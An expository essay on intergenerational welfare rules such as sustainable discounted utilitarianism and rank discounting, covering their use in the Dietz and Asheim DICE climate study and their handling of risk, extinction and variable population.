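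Figuieres, Long and Tidball (2016), in *The Mixed Bentham-Rawls Intertemporal Choice Criterion and Rawls’ Just Savings Principle*, proved that some of these patterns hold generally. When the best path is unique, the stock of capital or natural resources never rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Suppose it did, and returned to an earlier level. The society could improve its path by repeating that stretch if the generations in between did well enough, and otherwise could do at least as well by skipping it.

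They also show that in a society that builds up its stock, the gap between the poorest and richest generations is never larger than under DU. After some date the mixed path follows DU's rule for the remaining stock and approaches the same upper level, while its lowest level is at least as high as DU's. In a worked example, raising θ makes the poorest generations better off and lengthens the initial constant phase. They see this as making Rawls's view of saving more precise, since he wanted a poor society to accumulate until it could support just institutions and then allowed it to stop.

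Long and Martinet (2016), in *How to Take Rights Seriously*, replace the lowest utility with an index of minimum rights. Each right is a floor that must hold at every date, such as minimum consumption or biodiversity. Society chooses the floors together with its path of development, because a higher floor usually means giving up some discounted utility. In the finite-resource economy, where DU drives consumption towards zero, they find that a right to minimum consumption can make constant consumption the best path, even though the rule still discounts utility.

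### A poor generation before a prosperous future

The rules have different implications for the stream (2, 1, 4, 4, …), in which the second generation endures a hard transition and everyone afterwards prospers. The next table uses δ = 0.8 and, for the mixed rule, θ = 0.5 with the scaled form of DU. It also shows the effect of moving half a unit of utility from the first generation to the second. Only scores in the same row are comparable.

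| Rule | (2, 1, 4, 4, …) | (1.5, 1.5, 4, 4, …) | Smallest gain to generation 2 that justifies a loss of one unit to generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DU | 3.12 | 3.10 | 1.25 |
| SDU | 3.12 | 3.10 | 1.25 |
| Rank discounting | 3.08 | 3.10 | 0.8 |
| Mixed | 2.06 | 2.30 | 0.17 |

The last column is for transfers small enough to leave the second generation the poorer of the two. A one-for-one transfer to that generation makes things worse under DU and SDU because it lives later. The same transfer makes things better under rank discounting because the second generation is poorer, and much better under the mixed rule because it is the poorest of all.

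As in the stream 4, 2, 10, 10, …, SDU fails to protect the generation at 1 because it compares the present only with future welfare as a whole. Future welfare is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 4 = 3.4, which is above the first generation's 2. Even if the second generation had 0, future welfare would be 3.2, and SDU would still not protect that generation. But if everyone from the third generation on had 2.2 instead of 4, future welfare would be 1.96. The first generation would then count as better off than the future, and SDU would give no weight to its next small sacrifice for the second generation.

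A defender of SDU can reply that the example transfers utility, whereas real transfers are usually of income. With logarithmic utility, SDU would support the transfer whenever the first generation's income was more than 25 percent higher than the second's, because the extra utility a pound gives the poorer generation would outweigh the factor of 0.8.

This is a good reply when the poor generation comes next, but a weaker one when it is far off. Suppose that ten generations at 2 come before the generation at 1. SDU then gives the poor generation a weight of about 0.02, compared with 0.2 for the first generation, and the first generation would have to be more than nine times richer before SDU favoured a direct transfer. Rank discounting would still give the poor generation a weight of 0.2, and the mixed rule would give it 0.51.

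### Plans that later generations abandon

Later generations that apply SDU stick to the original plan because SDU satisfies Independent Future for all streams. Rank discounting doesn't, so later generations may want to change the plan. Suppose that the first generation has 3 and that later generations can have either (2, 5, 10, 10, …) or (1, 6.4, 10, 10, …). Under rank discounting with δ = 0.8, the whole stream, including the first generation's 3, scores 6.64 with the first option and 6.62 with the second, so the first generation plans for the first option. The second generation applies the rule only to itself and its successors, which gives scores of 7.60 and 7.62, so it switches to the second option.

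The two generations disagree because the first generation ranks between the second and the third. Including the first generation moves the third one place later in the ranking, which makes a gain to the third generation less valuable. The second generation could keep to the plan by including its predecessor in the ranking, but planners would then need to know how well off every past generation was.

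Zuber and Asheim concede that this could be a problem outside the two standard growth models. Those models cover steady development, but in a hard transition like the one in the example, the order of generations from worst-off to best-off differs from their order in time. They also point out that the usual method of working backwards from the future, which is particularly useful under uncertainty, doesn't work with this rule. Asheim and Zuber later extended rank discounting to populations of different sizes.

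The mixed rule has the same weakness. A first generation with 1 may plan for the second to accept 1.5 instead of 2, so that everyone later can have 4.2 instead of 4. This sacrifice leaves the minimum at 1. But once the first generation is gone, the second is the worst-off, and with equal weights the rule then ranks refusing the sacrifice above accepting it.

Figuieres and colleagues reply that time inconsistency is common among rules that don't rank outcomes by the near term alone, and suggest that each generation could choose its best response to what later ones will do. But SDU is such a rule, and it is time consistent.

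### How much one generation should count

The mixed rule also puts great weight on a single generation. In the transitional example, lowering every generation from the third onwards from 4 to 2.2 would count as an improvement if it raised the second from 1 to 2, because the score would rise from 2.06 to 2.064. Under rank discounting, the same change would lower welfare from 3.08 to 2.13.

A smaller θ makes the rule more moderate. With θ = 0.1, an even transfer from the first generation to the second still counts as an improvement, but each unit the second generation gains justifies a loss of only about 0.4 units for every later generation. The theory does not specify which value of θ is right.

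Lowering θ doesn't solve another problem, which is that one very poor generation can leave all the others unprotected. Suppose the first generation has 1 in either case, and later generations can have either 9.8 for ever, or 10 through the fortieth generation and 1 after that. The lowest utility is 1 in both options, so the mixed rule ranks them as DU does. With δ = 0.9, DU scores them at 8.92 and 8.97, so the mixed rule chooses the second for any θ. This is the Depletion problem again, and both SDU and rank discounting avoid it by giving the second option a score of 1.

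Long and Martinet's version can avoid this problem because it can include separate floors for forests, fish stocks or the climate. An early generation's poverty would lower the floor for consumption, but not necessarily the others. This protects later generations only if the planner can identify in advance the assets whose loss would impoverish them.

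## What changes when the rule is applied to climate policy

Climate models usually predict that people a century from now will be much richer than people today, even after the damage from warming. If that were certain, SDU and DU would lead to the same policy. To study the risk that this prediction is wrong, Asheim and Simon Dietz, an environmental economist at the London School of Economics, ran a standard model of climate and the economy 1,000 times with different assumptions. Consumption fell at some point in a small share of the runs, which was enough to make cutting emissions far more valuable under SDU than under DU.

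### The model and its uncertain parameters

Dietz and Asheim used the 2007 version of Nordhaus's DICE model. It treats the world as a single economy that produces one good from capital and labour, with productivity growing at a rate the modeller chooses. Production emits CO2. The oceans absorb some of it, and the rest warms the planet. A damage function converts the warming into a loss of output, and society divides the remaining output between consumption, investment and the cost of cutting emissions. The model runs in ten-year steps from 2005 to 2395, and they assumed that consumption would stay at its 2395 level from then on.

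In each run, Dietz and Asheim drew random values for eight parameters. They used the same eight as Nordhaus's own risk analysis and kept his distributions for the first six in the table.

| Parameter | Central value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial growth of productivity | 0.92% a year | 0.4 points |
| World population in the long run | 8.6 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Decline in emissions per unit of output | 0.7% a year | 0.2 points |
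| Total fossil fuel resources | 6,000 billion tonnes of carbon | 1,200 billion tonnes |
| Initial price of a technology that can eliminate emissions | $1,170 per tonne of carbon | $468 |
| Share of atmospheric CO2 that passes into the upper ocean each decade | 18.9% | 1.7 points |
| Climate sensitivity | 3°C | Lopsided, with a long upper tail |
| Coefficient for damage at high temperatures (α₃) | 0.082 | 0.028 |

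Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually results from doubling the CO2 in the atmosphere. Nordhaus had used a symmetrical bell curve, which implies only about a 0.1 percent chance that climate sensitivity is 6.3°C or more. Dietz and Asheim's lopsided curve raises that chance to 3 percent, which is still not extreme. Several of the estimates that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) compiled in 2007 put it at 5 to 10 percent. The economist Martin Weitzman saw a 1 percent chance of a sensitivity above 10°C, compared with about 0.1 percent on Dietz and Asheim's curve.

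They also made damage rise more steeply at high temperatures. If T is the warming since pre-industrial times, the share of output left after damage is

1 / (1 + α₁T + α₂T² + (α₃T)⁷)

Nordhaus's version stops at the squared term. A number raised to the seventh power is tiny when the number is well below 1 and huge when it is well above 1, so the extra term hardly matters at 3°C but can dominate at 6°C or more. (The last term appears as α₃T⁷ in the 2012 paper, but the form given here comes from *Spaces for Agreement* (Dietz and Matei, 2016), because only that form matches the losses in both papers.)

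| Damage function | Output lost at 5°C of warming | Warming at which half of output is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nordhaus, without the last term | 6% | 18°C |
| α₃ at its average | 7% | 11°C |
| α₃ three standard deviations above average | 25% | 6°C |

The steepest case is close to Weitzman's proposal. Dietz and Asheim point out that 5°C is about the difference between today's climate and the peak of the last ice age, which makes a loss of only 6 percent hard to believe.

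### Why only falling consumption matters

SDU and DU assign the same welfare to any stream that never falls, so their results for a run can differ only if consumption per person drops at some point. With climate damage switched off, average consumption in DICE grows from $6,667 in 2005 to $26,159 in 2105 and over $80,000 in 2205. Under business as usual, in which governments do little to control emissions, the probability that consumption falls from one decade to the next stays below 9 percent through 2205.

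Cutting emissions doesn't prevent some of these falls. Productivity growth has about a 1 percent chance of starting out negative, and in those runs people become poorer whatever happens to the climate. In other runs, climate damage is so severe that even strict controls don't prevent a decline. The chance of a fall during the rest of this century is therefore almost the same with or without emission cuts. In the 22nd century, however, falls become considerably more common under business as usual but not under the two emission-cutting policies that Dietz and Asheim tested.

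A later collapse can change SDU's weights even if it leaves people better off than they are today. Suppose that consumption follows DICE's growth path until 2205 and then drops permanently from $80,000 to $10,000. At a utility discount rate of 2 percent a year, DU gives everyone after the collapse a combined weight of about 2 percent. Under SDU, generations between about 2035 and 2205 have no weight, because each is better off than its future, which SDU values at $10,000. Only generations in the first three decades keep their weights, and the people after the collapse have a combined weight of 55 percent.

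The cost of cutting emissions today still counts in this run because people today are poorer than future generations. It would stop counting only if a deeper collapse left future generations poorer than people today.

### The value of two limits on CO2

Dietz and Asheim compared business as usual with two limits on atmospheric CO2 concentration. The looser limit was 560 parts per million, twice the pre-industrial level, and the stricter one was 420 parts per million, one and a half times the pre-industrial level. The concentration has since passed 420. They used a utility discount rate of 2 percent a year, set aversion to risk and inequality (η) at 2, and fixed saving at 22 percent of output. They calculated welfare for each run, with weights adjusted for population, and then averaged over the runs.

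They measured each policy's benefit by the change in stationary equivalent consumption, the constant level of consumption that would give the same welfare as the actual stream. This change is the permanent rise in consumption that the policy is worth.

| Limit on CO2 | Rule | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the pre-industrial level | SDU | −0.13% | 4.70% | 0.72% |
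| Twice the pre-industrial level | DU | −0.14% | 0.20% | 0.67% |
| One and a half times | SDU | −1.69% | 3.83% | 0.51% |
| One and a half times | DU | −1.70% | −0.67% | 0.41% |

The looser limit is worth over twenty times as much under sustainable discounted utilitarianism (SDU) as under discounted utilitarianism (DU). The stricter limit lowers average welfare under DU but raises it under SDU.

An invented example with the same discount rate and η shows how a few runs can have this effect. Suppose that emission cuts reduce consumption by 1 percent forever. Warming is harmless in 97 percent of runs, but in the other 3 percent it would reduce consumption by more than half after 200 years.

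| Run | Consumption without cuts | Consumption with cuts | Value of cuts under DU | Value of cuts under SDU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless warming (97%) | 10 for ever | 9.9 for ever | −1% | −1% |
| Severe damage (3%) | 10 for 200 years, then 4 | 9.9 for ever | 1.8% | 148% |
| Average | | | −0.9% | 3.5% |

In the severe run, the stationary equivalent without cuts is 9.7 under DU, because the disaster is far away. Under SDU it is 4, because everyone before the disaster is better off than those who come after it. Under SDU, a 3 percent chance of such a run is therefore enough to outweigh the cost of cuts in all the others.

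Dietz and Asheim emphasise that strict policies raise welfare under SDU, but in their figures the average gain is 0.87 points lower with the stricter of the two limits than with the looser one, under both rules. SDU adds 4.5 points to the value of each policy, which suggests that the looser limit already prevents most of the preventable declines.

### Other discount rates and the best schedule of cuts

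Dietz and Asheim repeated the comparison for utility discount rates from zero to 5 percent a year. At zero, the two rules agree, and the looser limit is worth about 33 percent of consumption and the stricter one 95 percent. The values are this large because welfare without discounting depends only on the level at which consumption finally settles, so losses to people alive today have no weight.

The value of both policies falls quickly as the discount rate rises. Under DU both eventually become harmful, though the loss from the looser limit is only about 0.01 percent at a 5 percent rate. Both remain beneficial under SDU over the whole range of rates. Dietz and Asheim consider this especially significant because it means a society can protect later generations from climate disasters without adopting a near-zero discount rate and the heavy saving that comes with it.

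They then searched for the best schedule of emission cuts under each rule. Society could also choose how much to save, which made the computation much harder, so they reduced the number of runs to 250. The best schedule under SDU cuts emissions at least as much as the best one under DU in every decade, and considerably more in the second half of this century and in the next.

Annual emissions still rise for at least a hundred years under both schedules, although more slowly than under business as usual. Dietz and Asheim attribute this to the 2 percent discount rate and expect emissions to peak earlier at a lower rate. In most runs, living standards have no lasting decline, so SDU gives future benefits the same weight as DU. Replacing DU with SDU therefore doesn't by itself justify the rapid cuts that governments have since promised.

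### How much depends on a few runs

For both policies, the average gain under SDU is larger than the gain at the 95th percentile. At least 950 of the 1,000 runs therefore have below-average gains, and the remaining 50 or fewer raise the average. Under the looser limit, the average gain is 4.70 percent of consumption. The 950 runs with the smallest gains contribute at most 0.68 percentage points of that. The top 50 contribute the other 4 or so points, so their average gain must be at least 80 percent of consumption. Without them, the average gain would be at most 0.72 percent, and SDU and DU would hardly differ.

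The figure of 4.70 percent is only as reliable as the assumptions about rare disasters. This dependence is not a mistake in the method. Fire insurance also gets nearly all its value from events that most customers never experience, and Dietz and Asheim say that concern for later generations and concern about uncertainty are closely linked here.

One weakness is the small number of runs. The worst outcomes require several parameters to have bad values at once. A climate sensitivity above 6.3°C has a probability of 3 percent, and a damage coefficient at least one standard deviation above average has a probability of 16 percent. If the two are independent, they coincide in about 5 of the 1,000 runs in the larger sample and about 1 of the 250 in the smaller one. Dietz and Asheim matched the smaller sample to the larger one's statistics, but their best schedule could still depend on a few runs.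 The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, because SDU welfare can't exceed DU welfare in any run and is lower only where there is a decline to prevent.

DICE's predictions for the distant future also matter far more under SDU. At 2 percent a year, DU gives everyone after 2395 a combined weight of about 0.04 percent, so an error about their consumption would hardly affect the result. In a run where consumption ends at its lowest level, SDU gives those people all the weight, so the value of the policy in that run depends on what DICE predicts for nearly four centuries from now.

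Business as usual is also an extreme comparison, because it assumes governments stick to the same policy even while warming destroys the economy. Real governments would probably respond, though perhaps too late to reverse much of the warming. To the extent that their response would help, the comparison exaggerates the benefit of committing to a policy now.

The model treats the world as one economy, so it probably misses many declines. Dietz and Asheim mention farming regions in Africa and low-lying coasts in South and Southeast Asia, where people could become poorer than they are today while the world average keeps rising. Unless richer regions compensated them, SDU would give much more weight to their losses than DU does. In a model that tracked such groups separately, the two rules could give different results even if the world economy did not collapse.

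### Newer evidence on warming and damage

Later research has narrowed the likely range of climate sensitivity. According to the online essay *Climate Sensitivity*, the IPCC's latest assessment kept 3°C as its best estimate and judged a value between 2 and 5°C very likely (at least 90 percent probable). Dietz and Asheim's curve puts about 25 percent of the probability outside that range, including 10 percent above 5°C. A curve of the same shape with only 5 percent above 5°C would lower the chance of exceeding 6.3°C from 3 percent to about 0.8 percent. If SDU's extra 4.5 points shrank in the same proportion, about 1.3 would remain. This rough estimate suggests that the effect would be smaller but still larger than the whole value of the looser limit under DU.

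The range is still in dispute. The essay also describes a 2023 estimate of 4.8°C, give or take 1.2°C, by the climate scientist James Hansen and colleagues. If that estimate is right, Dietz and Asheim's central value was much too low.

Expected emissions have fallen too. *Climate modellers cut the worst case for the first time* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports that the highest of the new standard scenarios leads to 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.6°C in the previous set. The old scenarios assumed that coal use would grow and renewable energy would stay expensive, and neither happened. But *The world is on track to warm 25% more* (Aris, 2026) reports research suggesting that the climate models scientists had set aside for predicting too much warming were the accurate ones. If so, existing policies would lead to 3.25°C of warming rather than 2.6°C. The same 25 percent increase would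 raise the highest new scenario to about 4.1°C, still below the previous 4.6°C.

SDU's advantage comes mainly from declines after 2100, so these figures don't settle the matter. At 3.3°C of warming, even Dietz and Asheim's steepest damage function reduces output by only about 4 percent, far too little to cancel a century of growth. A lasting decline would require emissions to continue long enough to cause much more warming later, which the new scenarios make less likely but don't rule out.

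The damage function is the least certain part of the model. Dietz and Matei write that there is essentially no empirical evidence about damage at high temperatures, and that "instead there are simply beliefs". A decade later, *Credible Discourse on Climate Policy* (2026) still describes the shape and parameters of damage functions as uncertain, and criticises climate economists for reporting their results with too much certainty. The probability of the runs that matter most under SDU is therefore still largely a matter of judgement.

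The case for early cuts doesn't depend on adopting SDU. In *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2023) built a financial model of climate risk consistent with the IPCC's latest assessment. They found support for the Paris Agreement's temperature targets under a variety of assumptions, and that the risk of high long-run damage justifies strict cuts in the near term. If a better treatment of risk already supports such cuts, changing the rule for comparing generations may alter the recommended policy less than it did in 2012.

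### What other rules recommend

The mixed Bentham–Rawls criterion can have the opposite effect on climate policy from SDU. Tol (2013) compared it with DU in *Climate policy with Bentham–Rawls preferences*. If utility never falls, the mixed criterion recommends weaker climate policy in the near term, because people today are the worst off and would have to pay for stronger policy. If utility falls, it recommends stronger policy. If a fall is possible but not certain, as in Dietz and Asheim's study, Tol concludes that the mixed criterion probably recommends weaker policy than DU.

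Unlike the mixed criterion, SDU gives today's people no extra weight in runs where consumption keeps growing. The two rules also respond to different disasters. In the example where consumption falls from $80,000 to $10,000, the poorest people are still those living in 2005 on $6,667, so the collapse doesn't change the lowest utility in the stream, and the mixed criterion gives it less weight than DU does. The mixed criterion gives a collapse extra weight only if it leaves someone poorer than people are now.

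Rank discounting gives that stream the same welfare as SDU, because only the generations below the long-run level of $10,000 have separate weights. It would therefore probably lead to similar policies in DICE. Dietz and Asheim hoped to apply one of these two rules to a model with separate groups of people. A public index lists later works that cite their paper, but none has a title that mentions a second climate simulation with either rule.

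Chichilnisky's rule adds a term for the long-run level of utility to discounted utilitarianism (DU). Botzen, van den Bergh and Chichilnisky (2017), in *Climate policy without intertemporal dictatorship*, tested it in the DICE climate-economy model, using utility in 2200 to represent the long run. The best policy lets warming reach about 3.5°C under DU and about a degree less without discounting. The results for Chichilnisky's rule depend almost entirely on the weights given to DU and the long-run term.

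| Weight on the discounted sum | Best policy under Chichilnisky's rule |
|---|---|
| 59/60 | Same as DU |
| One billionth | Slightly less warming than DU after 2155 |
| One ten-billionth | Close to undiscounted utilitarianism |
| One hundred-billionth | All industrial emissions end in 2015, and warming peaks at about 1°C |

Botzen and colleagues found no clear way to choose between these weights. SDU avoids this difficulty because the planner has no extra parameter to set. But Botzen and colleagues used average values for all of DICE's parameters. With those values, consumption keeps growing, so SDU would have given the same answer as DU. SDU therefore needs a model with explicit risks to make any difference.

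Giving priority to worse-off people can matter even without discounting. *Priority for the Worse Off and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Adler, Anthoff and colleagues, 2016) applied such a rule in RICE, a version of DICE with separate regions. The resulting estimate of the harm from an extra tonne of CO2 differed substantially from the estimate under DU.

Dietz and Matei tried to avoid choosing a rule. They used the same random version of DICE, again with 1,000 runs, to look for policies that would be better than business as usual for whole classes of discount and utility functions. None of their five limits, from 450 to 650 parts per million, passed the test exactly. Cutting emissions costs money early on, and it is a net loss in runs where productivity grows so slowly that emissions stay low anyway. But the violations were small, at most 0.4 percent of the total difference between the distributions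 they compared. They concluded that only people with an extreme combination of attitudes to time and risk would prefer business as usual.

This seems too strong given the earlier results. With a discount rate of 2 percent and an η of 2, both ordinary choices, DU rejected a limit of 420 parts per million, only slightly stricter than Dietz and Matei's 450. Their test also measures violations against the total difference between policies, which includes the enormous gains in a few disastrous runs. The violations therefore look small partly because those gains are so large, and the agreement Dietz and Matei found depends on the same rare disasters as the case for SDU.

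## How the rules handle risk and extinction

In their climate study, Dietz and Asheim calculated welfare for each of the 1,000 runs and then averaged the results. They could instead have averaged each generation's utility over the runs and then applied the rule once, to the stream of averages. The two methods always give the same result under DU but can differ under SDU. SDU's axioms assume that the generations never end, so anyone who applies the rule to extinction has to decide how to count the generations that never live.

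### Averaging before or after applying the rule

Ex post evaluation values each possible history and then takes the probability-weighted average of those values. Ex ante evaluation calculates each generation's expected utility and then values the resulting stream.

Suppose the present generation has 5. There is a 90 percent chance that all later generations will have 10 and a 10 percent chance that they will all have 2. With δ = 0.8, the scores are as follows.

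| What the rule evaluates | DU | SDU |
|---|---|---|
| The good history (5, 10, 10, …) | 9 | 9 |
| The bad history (5, 2, 2, …) | 2.6 | 2 |
| Ex post: average of the two histories | 8.36 | 8.30 |
| Ex ante: the expected stream (5, 9.2, 9.2, …) | 8.36 | 8.36 |

The expected stream rises, so ex ante SDU agrees with DU and takes no special account of the possible decline. Ex post, the present generation has no weight in the bad history, where it is better off than its successors. Its overall weight therefore falls from 0.2 to 0.18, while the weight of its successors there rises from 0.08 to 0.1. A small sacrifice by the present generation that helps only those successors is worthwhile ex post if they gain at least 1.8 units for each unit given up, whereas ex ante they must gain at least 2.5.

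Under SDU, ex post welfare is never the higher of the two. SDU takes the smaller of two numbers, and the average of the smaller numbers can't exceed the smaller of the two averages (a case of Jensen's inequality). Dietz and Asheim show that ex post welfare is strictly lower whenever the present could turn out either better or worse off than the future. DU applies the same weights in every history, so it has no gap between the two.

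Dietz and Asheim chose the ex post method because they treat people in different histories as different people. Those born in a history with severe warming would not be the same people as those born in a history with mild warming, so nobody in the distant future faces a gamble between the two. The usual case for ex ante evaluation is that a planner should respect the expected utility of a person facing a risk, but here no individual has that expected utility. Dietz and Asheim therefore ignore the present's gains in any history where the present is better off than its successors.

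This argument removes the usual reason for averaging first, but it doesn't prove that a planner must judge each history separately. Dietz and Asheim leave open which method has the better axiomatic basis for SDU. Their model also uses ten-year periods, so many people live through several and face risks of their own. They set these risks aside because differences between generations seemed more important.

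### A choice that changes with time

Under ex post evaluation, SDU loses one of its main advantages. Later generations that apply SDU keep to the original plan when the future is certain, but under risk they may depart from it, as Dietz and Asheim show with an example in which δ is 0.5.

A safe policy gives every generation a utility of 1. A gamble gives 1 in periods 0, 1 and 2, and then an equal chance of 5 or 0 in every period from period 3 onwards, with the same outcome throughout. In the good history, welfare is 5 in period 3, and working backwards gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 in period 2, 2 in period 1 and 1.5 in period 0. In the bad history, welfare is 0 at every date, because the generations in periods 0 to 2 are all better off than the future, which has welfare 0.

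| Date of evaluation | Gamble if it turns out well | Gamble if it turns out badly | Average | Safe policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Period 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Period 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Period 3, before the outcome is known | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 |

A planner in period 0 refuses the gamble, one in period 1 is indifferent, and one in period 2 accepts it, although nobody has learned anything new. Their choices differ because the early generations' utility of 1 counts in full under the safe policy but is ignored if the gamble fails. As those generations pass, a failure causes less utility to be ignored, so the gamble becomes more attractive.

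The gamble is acceptable under DU at every date, starting with a score of 1.19 in period 0. It is also acceptable at every date under ex ante SDU, because expected utility never falls. However, Dietz and Asheim note that the ex ante method can also produce reversals in other cases.

One remedy is for later planners to keep counting the utility that earlier generations would have wasted. In the example, a planner in period 2 who still includes periods 0 and 1 values the gamble at 0.75 and refuses it. The drawback is that choices then depend on what Dietz and Asheim, following earlier writers, call the "utilities of the dead". Suppose a second society faces the same options in period 2, but its two earlier generations had 0 instead of 1. Including them gives 0.375 for the gamble and 0.25 for the safe policy, so this society accepts the gamble, even though it differs from the first only in the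 utility of its past generations.

A planner must therefore accept either reversals or dependence on the past. Reversals seem the lesser problem if a society can commit to a plan early, but climate policy takes many decades, and later governments can easily abandon it.

### Three ways to enter extinction into SDU

Neither Asheim and Mitra's growth models nor the climate study includes a last generation. SDU's formulas still have implications for extinction, but these depend almost entirely on how one treats the generations that would have followed.

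One option is to keep the stream endless and assign the missing generations some fixed utility, such as 0, that is lower than that of anyone who lived. SDU then gives every history that ends in extinction a welfare of exactly 0, as it did for Depletion, whether humanity lasted for forty generations or forty million.

Under this treatment, a policy's value depends only on the histories in which people survive for ever. Delaying extinction by a million years adds no value unless it also raises the chance of avoiding extinction for ever. If extinction is certain eventually, as it is under any constant risk, however small, all policies tie. At a risk of 0.1 percent a year, the chance of survival is about 90 percent after a century and 0.005 percent after 10,000 years. Averaging utility across histories first doesn't solve the problem. If utility has an upper limit, expected utility approaches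 0 for later and later generations, and so does ex ante welfare. A planner could break the ties with DU, as in the repair for violations of strong Pareto, but every decision would then depend on DU alone.

A second option is to give the missing generations no weight, which one can do with the formula that Dietz and Asheim used for changes in population. They adopted the classical utilitarian view that a generation's importance is proportional to its size. But SDU compares the utility of a present person with future welfare, so both have to be in units of utility per person. They therefore scaled the weights to add up to 1 over all present and future people. Let Nₜ be the size of generation t and β the ordinary discount factor. The adjusted factor is

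δₜ = 1 − βᵗNₜ / (βᵗNₜ + βᵗ⁺¹Nₜ₊₁ + βᵗ⁺²Nₜ₊₂ + …)

This δₜ replaces δ in the SDU formula, and uₜ is the utility of each person in generation t. If β is 0.8 and population is constant, δₜ is also 0.8, and the present has a weight of 0.2 when it counts. If all later generations are twice as large, δₜ rises to 8/9 and the present's weight falls to 1/9.

If generation t is the last, all later population sizes are zero and δₜ is 0, so welfare equals that generation's utility. A stream that stays at 10 and then ends scores 10, the same as one that stays at 10 forever. The next table compares the two options with DU, using a discount factor of 0.9 and, in the DU column, setting missing generations at 0.

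| History | SDU, missing generations at 0 | SDU, missing generations without weight | DU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for ever | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 for three generations, then 9 for ever | 9 | 9 | 9.27 |
| 10 for forty generations, then extinction | 0 | 10 | 9.85 |
| 10 for one generation, then extinction | 0 | 10 | 1 |

If missing generations get no weight, SDU ranks extinction after a single generation above a future in which everyone has at least 9. It also ranks a catastrophe that kills everyone above one that leaves survivors who are poorer than their ancestors, even if the survivors' lives are good. Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average well-being, has the same fault. The fault comes from dividing by the size of the population. This division doesn't affect rankings when population follows the same path under every policy, but it can affect them when policy influences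 survival, because the divisor then differs between policies. DU can avoid the problem by using the undivided total, but SDU needs the division to compare the present with the future.

Both options therefore extend a theory designed for a population that policy doesn't affect. They fail in opposite ways, because the first gives no value to the length of a finite history and the second gives none to survival.

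A third option is to include the risk in the discount factor. If each generation has a probability π of being followed by another, the planner uses δπ in place of δ and applies SDU to the stream people will have if they survive. With δ = 0.9 and π = 0.99, the factor is 0.891. If this stream never falls, SDU equals DU with the same factor.

To compare policies with different risks, the planner must also undo the scaling that makes the weights add up to 1. Otherwise a constant utility stream of 10 scores 10 at any level of risk. Dividing the score by (1 − δπ) gives about 91.7 with the 1 percent risk and 100 without it, so the risk lowers welfare by 8.3 percent. These totals make sense only if a utility of 0 represents a life no better or worse than no life at all.

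This option gives sensible answers for growing societies, but only by making SDU the same as DU, and it works badly for declining ones. SDU gives (10, 5, 5, …) a value of 5 whatever the discount factor is, so the present generation's losses have no weight even if there is a 99 percent chance that nobody will follow. Under SDU, it would still be better to lower the present generation from 10 to 7 to raise successors who will probably never exist from 5 to 5.5. Ex post evaluation that gives missing generations no weight avoids this, because the present generation is the only one in most histories and counts in full in them.

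### Rank discounting when the number of people can vary

Asheim and Zuber dealt with changes in population more systematically for rank discounting than anyone has for SDU. Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Escaping the repugnant conclusion*, extended the rule to populations of any finite size. The new version ranks individual people instead of generations, and sets a critical level of well-being, c, as a standard for whether an extra life improves things. Let n be the number of people, u[1] the utility of the worst-off, and u(c) the utility at the critical level. Welfare is

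W = δ(u[1] − u(c)) + δ²(u[2] − u(c)) + … + δⁿ(u[n] − u(c))

By convention, a well-being of 0 is neutral for the person who has it, and lives above 0 are worth living. The critical level can be 0 or higher.

Asheim and Zuber wanted to avoid two well-known problems. If utilitarians add up u − u(c) without rank weights and set c at 0, they must accept what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population with excellent lives, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better. If they set c above 0, they must accept what Gustaf Arrhenius called the Very Sadistic Conclusion, that for any population with terrible lives, a large enough population with lives worth living, but below c, is worse.

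Both conclusions require that enough people can outweigh anything, and rank weights prevent this. With c = 0 and δ = 0.99, eleven people with a utility of 10 are better than any number of people with a utility of 1, because each additional person at 1 adds less than the one before. This avoids the Repugnant Conclusion, but many people will find it odd that eleven excellent lives outweigh ten billion modest ones. A δ much closer to 1 raises the number of excellent lives required, and as δ approaches 1 the rule approaches ordinary critical-level utilitarianism.

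Seven axioms determine the rule.

| Axiom | In words |
|---|---|
| Order | The planner can rank any two populations, and the rankings never run in a circle |
| Continuity | Among populations of one size, tiny changes cannot make a ranking jump |
| Suppes–Sen | Line up two populations of one size from worst-off to best-off. If the first is at least as high at every rank and higher at some, it is better |
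| Independence of the best-off | Adding the same person to two populations of one size doesn't change their ranking if nobody is better off than that person |
| Independence of the worst-off | Adding the same person to any two populations doesn't change their ranking if nobody is worse off than that person |
| Critical level | At some level c, an extra person makes no difference as long as nobody is above c |
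| Egalitarian equivalence | If one population is better than another, there is a level at which arbitrarily large equal populations rank between them |

Undiscounted critical-level utilitarianism satisfies the first six. The seventh limits the importance of numbers and forces the weights to shrink.

The rule still violates the Mere Addition Principle, under which adding a person whose life is worth living never makes things worse. Suppose δ is 0.5, c is 0 and one person has a utility of 10, which gives a welfare of 5. Adding a second person at 1 lowers welfare to 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 10 = 3, because the newcomer takes the first rank and moves the better-off person to the second. The newcomer would need a utility of at least 5 to avoid lowering welfare. The utility an added person needs therefore rises above c once some people are better off than c.

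Population size also affects how egalitarian the rule is. Copying two populations many times while keeping δ fixed eventually makes their ranking depend only on the worst-off people, as under leximin. A value of δ that seems moderately egalitarian for a village would therefore be extremely egalitarian for a world of billions.

### Ranking possible people by their probability

Asheim and Zuber (2014), in *Probability Adjusted Rank-Discounted Utilitarianism*, then added risk, and refined the proposal as Asheim and Zuber (2016), in *Evaluating intergenerational risks*. They started from the same premise as the climate study, that people in different histories are different people, but they did not judge each history separately. They put all possible people from all histories into one line, from worst-off to best-off. Each person takes up a length of the line equal to his or her probability of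 existing. The total length, ν, is the expected number of people who will ever live. Welfare is

W = ∫₀^ν e^(−kρ) [u(ρ) − u(c)] dρ

Here u(ρ) is the utility of the person at position ρ on the line, and k is the rate at which weight falls along it. If everyone is certain to exist, the formula ranks populations as the previous one does, with δ equal to e^(−k). The seven axioms also carry over, with probability-adjusted versions of size and rank. A person with a 50 percent chance of existing therefore counts the same as two equally well-off people with a 25 percent chance each.

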